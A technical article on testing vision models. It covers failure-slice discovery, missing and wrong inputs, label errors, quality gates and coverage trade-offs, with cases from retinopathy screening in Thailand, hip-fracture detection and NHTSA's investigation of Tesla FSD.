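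This check is useful because it rejects descriptions that fit the errors but are unrelated to the error rate. On a benchmark for which annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to expert-defined failure patterns, the method reached a precision of 0.73 among its ten top-ranked examples, compared with 0.63 for the best competing method. However, the benchmark is cleaner than real data because Zhang and colleagues replaced all predictions outside the defined slices with correct ones. Their main check also looks for the steepest rise in errors across many short stretches of the data, and when the data are noisy, that rise will sometimes be due to chance. They offer a stricter alternative based on rank correlation.

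*CB-SLICE* (2026) raises the more basic objection that most of these methods describe failures through a second model, such as CLIP, that has no connection with how the tested model reached its answer. It instead searches for slices inside *concept bottleneck models*, which score named concepts, such as an irregular border, and base their answers on those scores. The explanation then refers to concepts the model used. Most existing detectors do not work this way, so their developers would have to build a new model to use this method.

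### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A slice is useful only if people can work out from it where the model fails. Researchers had mostly judged slice discovery by whether people could find a description that fitted the images. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues checked whether the descriptions correctly identified where the model fails in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). According to them, a few earlier studies had checked people's beliefs about a model's failures, but none had done so for slice discovery.

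Fifteen computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning or computer vision took part in the study, which used a model that recognises objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs and described, for each group, the kind of photograph on which the model did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar program called PlaneSpot, and the rest were random samples of the model's errors. The students did not know where each group came from.

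To check a description such as "broccoli on pizza", Johnson and colleagues found up to 40 photographs that matched it and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that type of object in general. They had enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
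|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. This supports using Domino, but people who relied on it were wrong about a quarter of the time, and those who relied on PlaneSpot about half the time.

Students could not tell from the photographs when their descriptions were wrong. The number of photographs in a group that matched a student's description had almost no correlation with whether the description was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% across all the Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

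This can happen because the programs deliberately collect errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of all giraffes and also 30% of giraffes behind fences. If the data contain 100 giraffes behind fences, the model misses 30 of them, and a program can put 20 of those misses into one group. The model does no worse with a fence than without one, but the group seems to prove that fences cause errors because it leaves out the 70 giraffes behind fences that the model found.

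The students also disagreed with one another. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups and different descriptions for 30%. A team can use this disagreement by asking several people to describe each group independently and then testing every description. Doctors might do better than the students on medical images, since they know which differences matter, but the study did not test that.

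### Models that write reports

A detector's output is either right or wrong, but a written report can be partly right in many ways. Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, examined RadVLM, a vision-language model that writes reports on chest X-rays. It produced a description of the findings and a short conclusion for each of 3,000 X-rays. A radiologist then read the reports for a random sample of 100 and noted their problems, with these approximate results:

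| Problem | Reports (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Stock phrases with little detail about the case | 41 |
| Missed small or borderline abnormality | 23 |
| Missing or wrongly linked detail, such as size or location | 19 |
| Unnecessary alarm | 12 |
| Spelling mistakes or cut-off sentences | 11 |
| Main message not clear in the conclusion | 9 |
| Wrong side of the body | 6 |
| Present finding reported as absent, absent finding as present, or wrong degree of certainty | 5 |

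A report could have more than one problem, and the most common problems were not the most dangerous. A stock phrase wastes the reader's time, but a report that places fluid on the wrong side could lead a doctor to treat the wrong side of the chest.

Some errors are obvious only to a reader who knows what the model received. In one published example, RadVLM reported an "increase" in the fluid around the right lung, although it had received only one X-ray and had nothing to compare it with. Automatic scores do not reliably identify such reports. The similarity between RadVLM's conclusions and those of radiologists correlated only weakly (0.18) with a measure of how accurately its findings reproduced the clinical facts. A team that read only the reports with unusual wording would therefore miss many fluent reports with wrong facts.

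The audit's main limitation is that a single, unblinded reader made all the judgements. Alzughaibi treats the counts as hypothesis-generating and recommends that two or three chest radiologists score the reports independently. The figure of 41 seems especially uncertain because radiologists may disagree about when a phrase is too generic, whereas they should agree more easily on which side the fluid is.

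Most rows in the table are also types of error rather than failure modes, because they don't name a triggering condition. The missed abnormalities come closest to being failure modes, since the radiologist linked them to small or borderline changes. Before a developer could fix the "wrong side" errors, someone would need to find out when they happen, perhaps by comparing X-rays that show abnormalities on one side with those that show them on both.

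### Patterns that arise by chance

Anyone who studies a set of errors for long enough will find something that several of them share, and such a pattern can be hard to judge. If the ten errors in the hip-fracture audit had fallen at random among the 400 images, the chance of three or more landing on the six images with abnormal bones would have been about 1 in 4,600. That would be strong evidence if somebody had picked out those six beforehand. But the radiologist noticed the abnormal bones after seeing the errors, and she could have noticed many other things, such as the patient's position, the exposure or the shape of the pelvis. Across 1,000 unrelated groups of six images, the chance that at least one would contain three or more of the errors is about one in five.

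Abnormal bone is a more plausible cause of errors than most of those 1,000 groups, which counts in its favour. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also reply that an audit is meant to discover possible sources of poor performance, not to show a statistically robust effect. This is a good defence of looking for patterns, but it makes the 50% error rate a reason to investigate rather than an estimate to rely on. The rate will probably be lower on new cases, because the calculation includes the three errors that suggested the pattern.

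To test the pattern, the team should first write down exactly what counts as an abnormal bone, and then, without looking at the model's output, collect new X-rays that meet the definition. It should compare the model's error rate on these X-rays with its error rate on normal bones from patients of similar age with similar fractures. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also retrieve examples that contradict a user's hypothesis, which here would mean abnormal hips that the model got right. For a condition that can be cropped out, such as ink, the team can use paired images instead.

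Collecting enough X-rays of a rare bone disease could take months. In the meantime, a hospital could have a doctor read these patients' X-rays without relying on the model. Only six of the 400 test images showed abnormal bones, so this would add little work.

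## Testing with missing images and incomplete or wrong records

Reviewing errors on complete cases does not show how a model behaves when an input is missing. Many vision systems need several inputs. A brain-tumour program may take four MRI sequences, which are scans of the same head at different scanner settings. A car may combine six cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. The clinic's melanoma detector may use three photographs of a mole, the patient's age and the body site.

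Losing one input can disable a model even when the others still work. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) tested BEVFusion-MIT, which combines cameras and LiDAR to detect objects around a car. Its mean average precision was 66.9% with all inputs, 56.2% without cameras and 0.0% without LiDAR. A detector that used only cameras scored 32.6% on the same data, so the camera images contained enough information to find many of the objects. BEVFusion-MIT probably failed without LiDAR because it always had LiDAR during training and came to depend on it.

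### Why an input is missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin distinguished three kinds of missing data. Suppose that a brain scan lacks the sequence that staff normally take after injecting a contrast agent:

| Kind | What decides whether the input is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing to do with the patient or the images | A server fault deletes one sequence in fifty |
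| Missing at random | Only information that the team has | Staff skip the injection when the record shows poor kidney function |
| Missing not at random | The missing input itself, or something else that nobody recorded | Staff delete the sequence because the patient moved and spoiled it |

*ICYM2I* (Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from driving. LiDAR data are missing at random if the sensor fails in extreme weather that the video shows, but missing not at random if it fails because of the temperature, which the video cannot show. A team cannot tell from the data alone which case applies, so it has to ask the people who run the scanners or the cars.

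Deleting inputs at random from complete cases imitates only data that are missing completely at random, but in real use, patients with complete data often differ from the rest. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025) studied hospital patients with up to four inputs: structured records, chest X-rays, radiology reports and discharge summaries. Of the patients with all four, 20.7% returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the others. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones.

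A team that deletes X-rays at random from complete records will test the model mostly on sicker patients, whereas the patients who really lack an X-ray may be healthier. *GLR-MM* (2026), which introduces a model for chest X-rays and patient records, uses random deletion to compare designs under controlled conditions, but acknowledges that this method does not reproduce every clinical workflow.

Discarding incomplete cases can also distort how useful an input seems. Choi and colleagues generated artificial data in which two inputs predicted the outcome about equally well, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.84. They then deleted half the values of the second input, with the chance of deletion depending on the first. On the complete cases, the first input's AUC fell to 0.66 and the second's rose to 0.93, so a team could have concluded that the first input hardly mattered.

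They corrected this by giving each complete case a weight of 1 divided by its probability of being complete. If 80% of inpatients and 20% of outpatients have an X-ray, each inpatient with an X-ray counts as 1.25 patients and each outpatient with one counts as 5. In the artificial data, the weighting brought the AUCs back to 0.83 and 0.85. The method is not guaranteed to work when data are missing not at random, and it cannot correct for a type of patient who never has the input.

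### Testing the patterns that occur

The team should start by tallying the combinations of inputs that arrive in a consecutive series of cases. With n inputs, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible combinations that contain at least one input. Four MRI sequences give 15, few enough to test them all, but six cameras and a LiDAR give 127. When there are too many to test, the team can test the combinations found in the series, the loss of each single input, and the loss of any group that could fail together, such as two cameras on the same cable.

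The team should present missing inputs to the model in the form the real software would send. A failed camera might produce a black frame, repeat its last picture or send nothing, and a model may handle these differently. For video, the team should remove runs of consecutive frames as well as scattered ones. Losing ten frames in a row could hide a pedestrian stepping into the road, even though losing ten scattered frames may do little harm.

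Testers also need to report results separately for each output. In brain scans, researchers usually measure how well a model outlines the whole tumour, its core and the *enhancing* part, which brightens after the contrast injection. Their measure is the *Dice score*, which is twice the number of pixels shared by the model's outline and the expert's, divided by the two outlines' combined pixel count. *Virtual Nodes Guided Dynamic Graph Neural Network for Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2026) compares five methods built for missing sequences. Given only FLAIR, a sequence taken without contrast, the methods scored 84.4% to 89.0% on the whole tumour but 23.8% to 49.6% on the enhancing part.

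Here is a small example for the enhancing part, with invented figures:

| Sequences available | Share of patients | Dice score |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 70% | 80% |
| All except T2 | 12% | 78% |
| All except contrast-enhanced T1 | 15% | 45% |
| FLAIR only | 3% | 40% |

The plain average of the four scores is 60.8%. Weighting each score by how often its pattern occurs gives 0.70 × 80 + 0.12 × 78 + 0.15 × 45 + 0.03 × 40 = 73.3%, a better estimate of the average over all patients. Raising the FLAIR-only score by 10 points would add only 0.3 points to this average, while the same improvement for the other patients without the contrast sequence would add 1.5. The team should report the weighted average together with the average score for all patients without the contrast sequence, because they make up 18% of patients and score only about 44%.

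The weights correct for how common each pattern is but not for differences between patients. Where possible, the scores should come from patients who really lacked the input, with reference outlines based on a later, complete scan.

*AMGFormer* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests all 15 combinations and claims that its model's performance varies by less than 0.5%, compared with over 40% for existing methods. That would mean the model outlines the enhancing tumour almost as well without the contrast sequence as with it. This is surprising enough that another team should reproduce it before a hospital relies on it. The data in this field are also narrow, since most studies of missing sequences use only the BraTS collection of gliomas, one family of brain tumours, according to *D3Seg* (2026).

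Clinical knowledge does not always predict which missing sequence will hurt a particular model most. *BMDS-Net* (2026) tested several models trained on complete scans by replacing one sequence at a time with zeros. Averaged over the three tumour regions, losing T2 reduced performance more than losing the contrast sequence. *Probing and Inducing Clinical Modality Grounding in Brain Tumor Segmentation* (2026) uses the same procedure to find which inputs a model relies on. If the score barely changes when a sequence is removed, the model makes little use of it.

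Averages over cameras can mislead too. In *M²-Occ*, Lin, Peng and colleagues (2026) removed views from SurroundOcc, a model that uses six cameras to predict which parts of the space around a car are occupied. Its intersection over union was 31.2% with all six cameras, 27.7% with one missing, 20.0% with three missing and 13.6% with five missing. Losing the rear camera reduced it to 23.5%, but losing the front-left camera reduced it only to 29.8%.

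### Wrong values

A wrong value can be more dangerous than a missing one because it looks like an ordinary value. The best test runs the same case twice, with the correct record and with one deliberate mistake, and compares the outputs. A team could try these mistakes:

- Swapped sides: the record says "left hip" for an X-ray of the right hip, or the software has mirrored the image.
- Wrong units: a weight of 70 kg arrives as 154 because someone entered pounds. In image metadata, a pixel width of 0.5 mm instead of 0.25 mm doubles every length the model measures.
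- Stale records: the patient had an implant fitted last month, but the record predates the operation.
- Mismatched patients: the image belongs to one patient and the record to another.

To test for mismatched patients, the team should swap records between similar people as well as at random. Software can easily catch a child's record attached to an elderly woman's X-ray. If both patients are women in their eighties, the system may have no way to detect the error, and the test will show how much harm the wrong record does.

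The size of each mistake should vary, as with image corruptions. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) multiplied numerical values in census records by 10, 100 and 1,000, and deleted fields according to each of Rubin's three kinds of missing data. A factor of 1,000 can test whether the system rejects impossible values, but a factor of 2.2, from confusing kilograms with pounds, will more often produce a plausible number.

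In a car, the equivalent errors are in position and timing. Zhang and colleagues rotated the recorded position of the cameras relative to the LiDAR by up to 5 degrees, shifted it by up to half a metre, and delayed one sensor by up to three frames. Data from each sensor still looks normal after these changes, but the two sensors show the same object in different places. Their modified detector continued to score higher than the original as these faults grew.

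### Filling in, flagging and dropping inputs

The simplest way to handle a missing value is to fill it in, for example with the average from the training data. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) cites a theoretical result that simple filling can work well for prediction if the model is flexible enough to learn to compensate. However, *SHIFT* (2026), which predicts cancer survival from genetic records, reports that the performance of its comparison models depended heavily on the filling method. Its own model avoided filling in values but scored only about 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing, so its approach still needs a stronger test.

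Lin and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the features of a missing camera view from the edges of the neighbouring views. With the rear camera missing, this raised the SurroundOcc model's overall score from 23.5% to 27.9% and its road-surface score from 28.1% to 34.2%, but its pedestrian score fell from 8.7% to 6.0%. Neighbouring cameras can show where a road continues but may miss a small person in the gap between them. With a different base model, the method raised the pedestrian score, although most of that gain also appeared with all six cameras working. A team should therefore check the scores for the objects that matter most before accepting a better average.

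A *missing-value flag* is an extra model input that marks whether a value is real or filled in. The evidence for flags is mixed. In the simulations of *Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (2022), flags helped slightly when data were missing not at random, but they could make predictions worse if missingness depended on the outcome during development and the model later received complete records. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) found that three methods of predicting bloodstream infections performed similarly with and without flags.

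Developers can also remove inputs at random during training, so that the model has to learn to manage without them. Zhang and colleagues' results show that this can work badly or well. Their full method, Grace-BEV, first trains a camera-only path and then teaches the network how to combine it with LiDAR. These are the mean average precision scores:

| Detector | All inputs | No LiDAR | No cameras |
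|---|---|---|---|
| Standard BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Standard design, inputs dropped in training | 56.1% | 12.1% | 44.1% |
| Grace-BEV, only cameras dropped in training | 67.8% | 5.2% | 60.8% |
| Grace-BEV, cameras and LiDAR dropped in training | 68.3% | 32.8% | 63.6% |

Simply dropping inputs helped a little when LiDAR failed but lowered performance by more than ten points when all the sensors worked. Grace-BEV avoided that loss, but it failed without LiDAR unless its training had included that case. When LiDAR was missing, even the full method just matched the camera-only detector's 32.6%. This comparison is useful for any model, because a combined system that does worse than a simple model using the remaining inputs is wasting information.

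Another driving model trained with dropped inputs, MambaFusion (2026), kept 85.2% of its mean average precision without cameras and 67.3% without LiDAR. *MambaFusion* says this preserves "essential safety margins", but the percentages don't establish that. A car that misses a third more pedestrians may not be safe to drive, and the system could instead stop driving when an essential sensor fails.

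The test must use whichever response the team chooses. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* (2025) compares how prediction models perform in validation and in use, and attributes part of the difference to missing data being handled differently. If the clinic's software enters 0 for an unknown age but the testers enter the average age of 61, they are testing a different system from the one the clinic will use.

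### When a missing test is a clue

Doctors order tests when they suspect a problem, so a model can learn from the order itself. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, with flags for laboratory tests that nobody ordered. At the first hospital, 2.1% of emergency visits involved sepsis, and 89% of all visits had no result for lactate, a substance in the blood that doctors measure when they suspect sepsis.

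Suppose that, among 1,000 such patients, 110 have a lactate test and 10% of those have sepsis, compared with 1% of the other 890. That makes about 20 cases. A model whose only input is the flag will correctly learn to give tested patients a risk of 10% and untested patients a risk of 1%. If the hospital then starts testing everyone, the model will give all 1,000 patients a risk of 10% and predict 100 cases, although there are still about 20. The model overpredicts because a test no longer indicates that a doctor suspected sepsis.

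A real model would also use the test results, which would limit the damage. But the problem can also arise without a deliberate change of policy. At a second hospital in the same study, only 77% of patients lacked a lactate result. Images can carry similar clues, as *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) reports.

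Removing the flags may not solve this, because a model can often detect a filled-in value. A team can check for the problem by taking patients who had no test, adding a normal result and changing the flag to "ordered". For most of these patients, the predicted risk should stay about the same or fall. If it rises, the model is treating the order as a sign of disease. The team should also test the model on data from another hospital, or from after a change in ordering practice, and record which practice the model depends on.

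### Wrong reference labels

Unlike the input problems above, wrong reference labels in a test set distort only the model's measured performance. Suppose a model classifies X-rays as "fracture" or "no fracture" and is right 98% of the time, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors. Its measured accuracy will be 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03 = 95.1%, and more than half of its apparent errors will be label errors. A team that sorts these apparent errors to find failure modes could spend most of its time on cases the model got right.

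Wrong labels are common even in widely used test sets. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used a program to find suspicious labels in ten such sets and asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. They also found that when enough examples were mislabelled, correcting the labels could change which of two models scored higher.

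Programs that look for suspicious labels work best when mistakes are scattered. Islam and colleagues studied training labels whose mistakes follow a pattern. They corrupted clean images, had several models label the corrupted versions, and took one model's answer at random as the new label. This produced 90 sets in which the cause of the wrong labels was known. Heavy noise, for example, led the models to label many animals and vehicles as frogs. In one set, only 24% of the images labelled "frog" showed one.

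They then tried *Co-Teaching*, which trains two networks and keeps the examples that are easy to learn, on the assumption that wrong labels are harder. On an older benchmark with about 48% wrong labels, it reached 65.8% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training. On two of the new sets with similar shares of wrong labels, it reached 42.8% and 44.9%, compared with 59.1% and 60.6% for ordinary training. The wrong labels in these sets followed a pattern that the networks could learn, so Co-Teaching kept many of them.

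The old and new sets gave similar results when 10–20% of the labels were wrong, and the labels came from models rather than people, so a carefully labelled medical set may not have this problem. But the same mechanism can affect test sets. If radiologists and a model both mistake blurred fractures for healthy bone, the label and the output will agree, and a search for surprising labels will miss the mistake.

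Relabelling by several readers helps when their errors are independent. If each of three readers is wrong on 10% of images, a majority vote will be wrong on 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. If all three are wrong on the same blurred images, the vote will still be wrong on 10%. Blurred images therefore need outside evidence, such as a repeat X-ray. The readers should also work separately, without seeing the old label.

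Readers who recheck the labels should include cases on which the model and the label agree, because checking only the disagreements can only raise the model's score. Suppose a model disagrees with the labels on 50 of 1,000 X-rays, and the readers find that the model was right on 20 of them. Its accuracy rises from 95% to 97%. If 10 of the 950 labels that the model agreed with are also wrong, its true accuracy is 96%. Checking a random fifth of those 950 would turn up about two of the ten, and counting each as five would give a fairer estimate.

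## Whether to refuse, repair or accept poor inputs

Once a team knows which inputs make its model fail, it has to decide how the system should handle them. The system can refuse such an input, repair it before passing it to the model, or accept it as it is, which requires a model that works on degraded data.

Refusal makes most sense when the image lacks the information needed to answer the question. For example, clinics photograph the back of the eye to screen for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness. A dense cataract blocks the camera's view, so nobody can grade the photograph. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* points out that a patient with such a cataract needs to go to an eye clinic anyway. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a figure of 50% for the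 rate of significant eye disease among patients with ungradable images. For these patients, reporting that the image can't be graded and recommending referral is better than guessing about retinopathy.

Restoring a degraded image can spare a patient a second visit or another dose of radiation. It can also help a model trained on clean images, because the restored image looks more like the training data even if it contains no more information than the degraded one.

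The case for making the model handle poor inputs is that they are often ordinary. A patient with a broken hip may be unable to lie still for a better X-ray, and a car can't leave the road whenever the sun is low. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* recommends that training data reflect the variety of the real world, including differences in data quality. Refusing a poor image that still contains the evidence wastes information that a better model could use.

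### Quality gates and abstention by confidence

A quality gate checks an input before anyone uses the model's output. It typically scores the image on properties such as sharpness, brightness and how much of the retina is visible, then compares the score with a threshold. If the score is too low, the system can reject the image, ask for another, or show the output with a warning. Developers can write the rules by hand or train a separate network on images that experts have graded for quality. They can also build the gate into the model, as in *Deep Learning Fundus Image Analysis for Diabetic Retinopathy and Macular Edema Grading* (2019), where one version of the model sorts every photograph into "ungradable", "referable" (bad enough to need a specialist) or "non-referable".

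Abstention by confidence uses the model's score instead. If the operating point is 0.5, the system might withhold its answer and pass the case to a person when the score is between 0.3 and 0.7.

The quality gate and abstention catch different failures. A sharp photograph with borderline signs of disease passes the gate, but its score may be close to 0.5, so the system abstains. Blur can erase the tiny bleeds that mark early retinopathy and make the eye look healthy, and the model may then give a very confident score of 0.02. Only the gate could stop that error. A photograph with ink around a mole can pass both checks, since it is sharp and the ink may push the score far above the operating point.

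### Coverage and the errors that remain

*Coverage* is the share of all incoming cases for which the system gives an answer. The other figure a team needs is the error rate among the accepted cases:

Coverage = accepted cases / all cases

Error rate among accepted cases = errors on accepted cases / accepted cases

Suppose a clinic runs a model on 1,000 photographs with the gate switched off, and finds these errors:

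| Quality | Photographs | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Slightly blurred | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Blurred | 120 | 18 | 15% |
| Very blurred | 80 | 32 | 40% |

The developers can then work out what each setting of the gate would do:

| The gate refuses | Coverage | Errors left | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 72 | 7.2% |
| Very blurred | 92% | 40 | 4.3% |
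| Blurred and very blurred | 80% | 22 | 2.8% |
| Everything except sharp | 60% | 12 | 2.0% |

Refusing the 80 worst photographs prevents 32 errors, or one for every 2.5 refusals. Refusing the next 120 prevents one error for every 6.7 refusals, and refusing the 200 slightly blurred ones prevents one for every 20. The error rate among accepted cases falls at every step, so a developer who reports only that rate can make a product look better by refusing more patients.

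The threshold for refusing an image depends on how much harm a refusal does compared with an error. If an error is ten times as bad, the gate should refuse any image with more than a one in ten chance of an error, which here means the blurred and very blurred photographs. Counting each refusal as 1 and each error as 10, the total harm is then 200 + 220 = 420, compared with 480 if the gate refuses only the very blurred photographs and 520 if it accepts only sharp ones. If an error is only five times as bad as a refusal, the threshold rises to one in five, and the gate should refuse only the very blurred photographs. To set the threshold well, a team therefore needs to know what happens to the people whose images are refused.

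### A fifth of images refused in Thai clinics

The best-known account of what happens to poor inputs comes from a system Google built to detect diabetic retinopathy. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand. They describe a tension between the image quality the model required and what clinics with few resources could supply.

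Before the system arrived, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist. Beede and colleagues report that nurses usually emailed normal-looking images in batches covering several weeks and received results one or two weeks later. MIT Technology Review's article on the study, *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, says the process could take up to ten weeks. The model could in principle give a result in under ten minutes, with more than 90% accuracy.

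But the system also had a quality gate, which rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the same article. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Accounts of the rejection rate differ, perhaps because conditions varied between clinics. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for screening in Thailand.

Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. This frustrated the nurses, especially when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected photograph, and they sometimes retook or edited images to get them accepted. Counts of rejected images also leave out patients whom nurses discouraged from taking part in the study. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports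 that some nurses did this because they worried about the time, cost and travel that an on-the-spot referral could involve.

Someone also has to handle the cases a model refuses. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and aimed to screen 60% of those people each year. If one in five screened patients had to see a specialist because their photograph was unreadable, that would add 540,000 visits a year, or 2,700 per specialist.

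A gate that refuses poor photographs can leave more disease undetected than accepting them would. Suppose 24 of the 120 patients with blurred photographs in the earlier example have retinopathy, and the model's 18 errors across all 120 are nine missed cases and nine false alarms. If the gate refuses all 120 photographs and half the patients never see the specialist, about 12 people with retinopathy will go undiagnosed, compared with nine if the photographs were accepted.

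Switching the gate off would not necessarily have been better, because the patients who did travel would have had a proper examination and some of the rejected photographs were probably unreadable. After the study, Google's team and local staff looked at training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and at improving how the model handled imperfect images. Better photographs could also help. MDedge reports a US study in which 42.5% of retinal photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. One of the researchers named the photographers as a key difference, since the specialty clinics used someone trained in eye photography and the primary care sites used medical assistants. The patients may have differed too, so training alone might not close the gap.

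The screening programme in a later study in Thailand, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, referred patients if their images were ungradable or if they had retinopathy, swelling of the central retina or poor eyesight. It referred 2,412 of 7,651 patients (31.5%) on one of these grounds. Specialists also checked every image as a safety measure. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening retinopathy was 94.7%, but a health service planning to use it would also need to know the referral rate, which determines how many appointments it has to provide.

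### Counting the tests that a study leaves out

Removing poor images before calculating results can have the same effect as a quality gate. In *A Human-Algorithm Integration System for Hip Fracture Detection on Plain Radiography*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested a detector in three emergency departments in Taiwan. Doctors ran it 632 times in just over four months, but the analysis covers only 587 X-rays. The detector was right on 544 of them, giving the published accuracy of 92.67%.

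The other 45 tests make up 7% of the total. Accuracy falls to 544 / 632 = 86.1% if they all count as failures and rises to 589 / 632 = 93.2% if they all count as successes. Neither figure is a fair estimate, because Cheng and colleagues excluded tests for three different reasons: poor image quality, the wrong type of image (such as a chest X-ray or a CT scan), and X-rays of children.

A detector for adult hips shouldn't have to find fractures in children, so leaving children's X-rays out of the accuracy figure is reasonable. Leaving out poor X-rays of adult hips is less reasonable, because doctors will keep running the detector on them. Cheng and colleagues excluded 45 tests but do not say how many they excluded for each reason. If 15 were poor X-rays of adults and the detector was wrong on all of them, its accuracy on adult hips would be 544 / 602 = 90.4%. If 40 were, it could be as low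 as 544 / 627 = 86.8%.

In the workflow that Cheng and colleagues describe, a doctor starts the detector from the image viewer, and the system crops the image, sends it to a server and returns a probability of hip fracture. Without a check on the type of image, a doctor who started the detector on a chest X-ray could have received a probability for that too. Accepting only images recognised as pelvic X-rays would prevent this and would exclude almost no images that the detector could usefully assess.

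The doctors could still look at every X-ray themselves, which limited the harm. With the detector's help, they identified 265 of the 267 fractures in the analysed set, while the detector alone identified 243.

Other studies apply the filter earlier. *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022) started with 7,454 photographs from a Spanish screening programme and kept the 7,195 that staff considered gradable. This removed 3.5% of the photographs and excluded 81 of the 3,270 patients entirely. A study should report how many tests people started, how many it excluded for each reason, and the results on the rest, so that readers can calculate these losses.

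### Testing the gate

To test a gate, the team has to run the model on every image, including those the gate refuses, and compare the outputs with the correct labels. For the clinic's 1,000 photographs, with the gate set to refuse the blurred and very blurred ones, the results are:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 778 | 22 |
| Refused | 150 | 50 |

The gate stops 50 of the 72 errors (69%) but also withholds 150 of the 928 correct answers (16%). Refusing 200 photographs at random would stop only about 14 errors.

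The team should look most closely at the 22 errors among accepted images, because users will see those outputs without a warning. Some will be errors on good photographs, which no quality gate could catch. Others will be on photographs with faults that the gate doesn't measure. Many sharpness measures, for instance, add up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Noise increases those differences, so a photograph that is both blurred and noisy can score higher for sharpness than one that is only blurred. The team should therefore test the gate on combinations of faults, and on faults its developers did not consider.

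It should also include inputs outside the task, like the negative images in WildDash. Examples are the wrong body part, a black frame or a photograph of a wall. The gate should refuse all of these, but a sharpness check alone will accept many of them.

A second test is to ask experts whether each image is readable. This shows whether the gate refuses images that a nurse or doctor could have used, which was one of the complaints in Thailand. But experts disagree about which images are readable. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, the share of images that readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%. In *The diagnostic accuracy of diabetes retinopathy screening*, three levels of graders at two county hospitals found 89.4%, 80.5% and 82.8% of the eye images gradable.

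If a gate refuses 150 of 1,000 photographs, a strict reader who rejects 270 will conclude that it wrongly accepted at least 120, while a lenient reader who rejects 30 will conclude that it wrongly refused at least 120. The team should use several readers and report the range. It can set the threshold more reliably by checking whether the model was right, provided the labels come from something better than the poor photograph.

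Coverage should also be measured separately for each subgroup. Cataracts are more common in older people, so a gate that refuses 10% of all patients might refuse 25% of those over 80, which would not be visible in the overall figure.

### Tesla's degradation detection

A clinic can usually wait a few minutes for a second photograph. In a moving car, a gate for poor images also has to act in time, and an investigation of Tesla shows what can go wrong. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay attentive and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began dropping radar to rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to detect poor camera visibility and alert the driver.

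On October 17, 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for car safety, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. There had been four crashes by then, including one in which a Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. In its first request for information, *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA said it would focus on reduced visibility from "relatively common traffic occurrences". Any driver meets these conditions, so "edge case" is a poor label for them.

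In March 2026, NHTSA raised the case to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. A Reuters story in Malay Mail reports nine incidents that may be linked to the problem, including one fatal crash and two with injuries, and six more that the agency was still examining.

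In the crashes it had reviewed, NHTSA found that the system either did not detect the conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. NHTSA (2026), which opened the new analysis, describes further crashes in similar conditions in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The input check and the object detector thus failed together, which is the worst combination because the driver had no reason to think anything was wrong.

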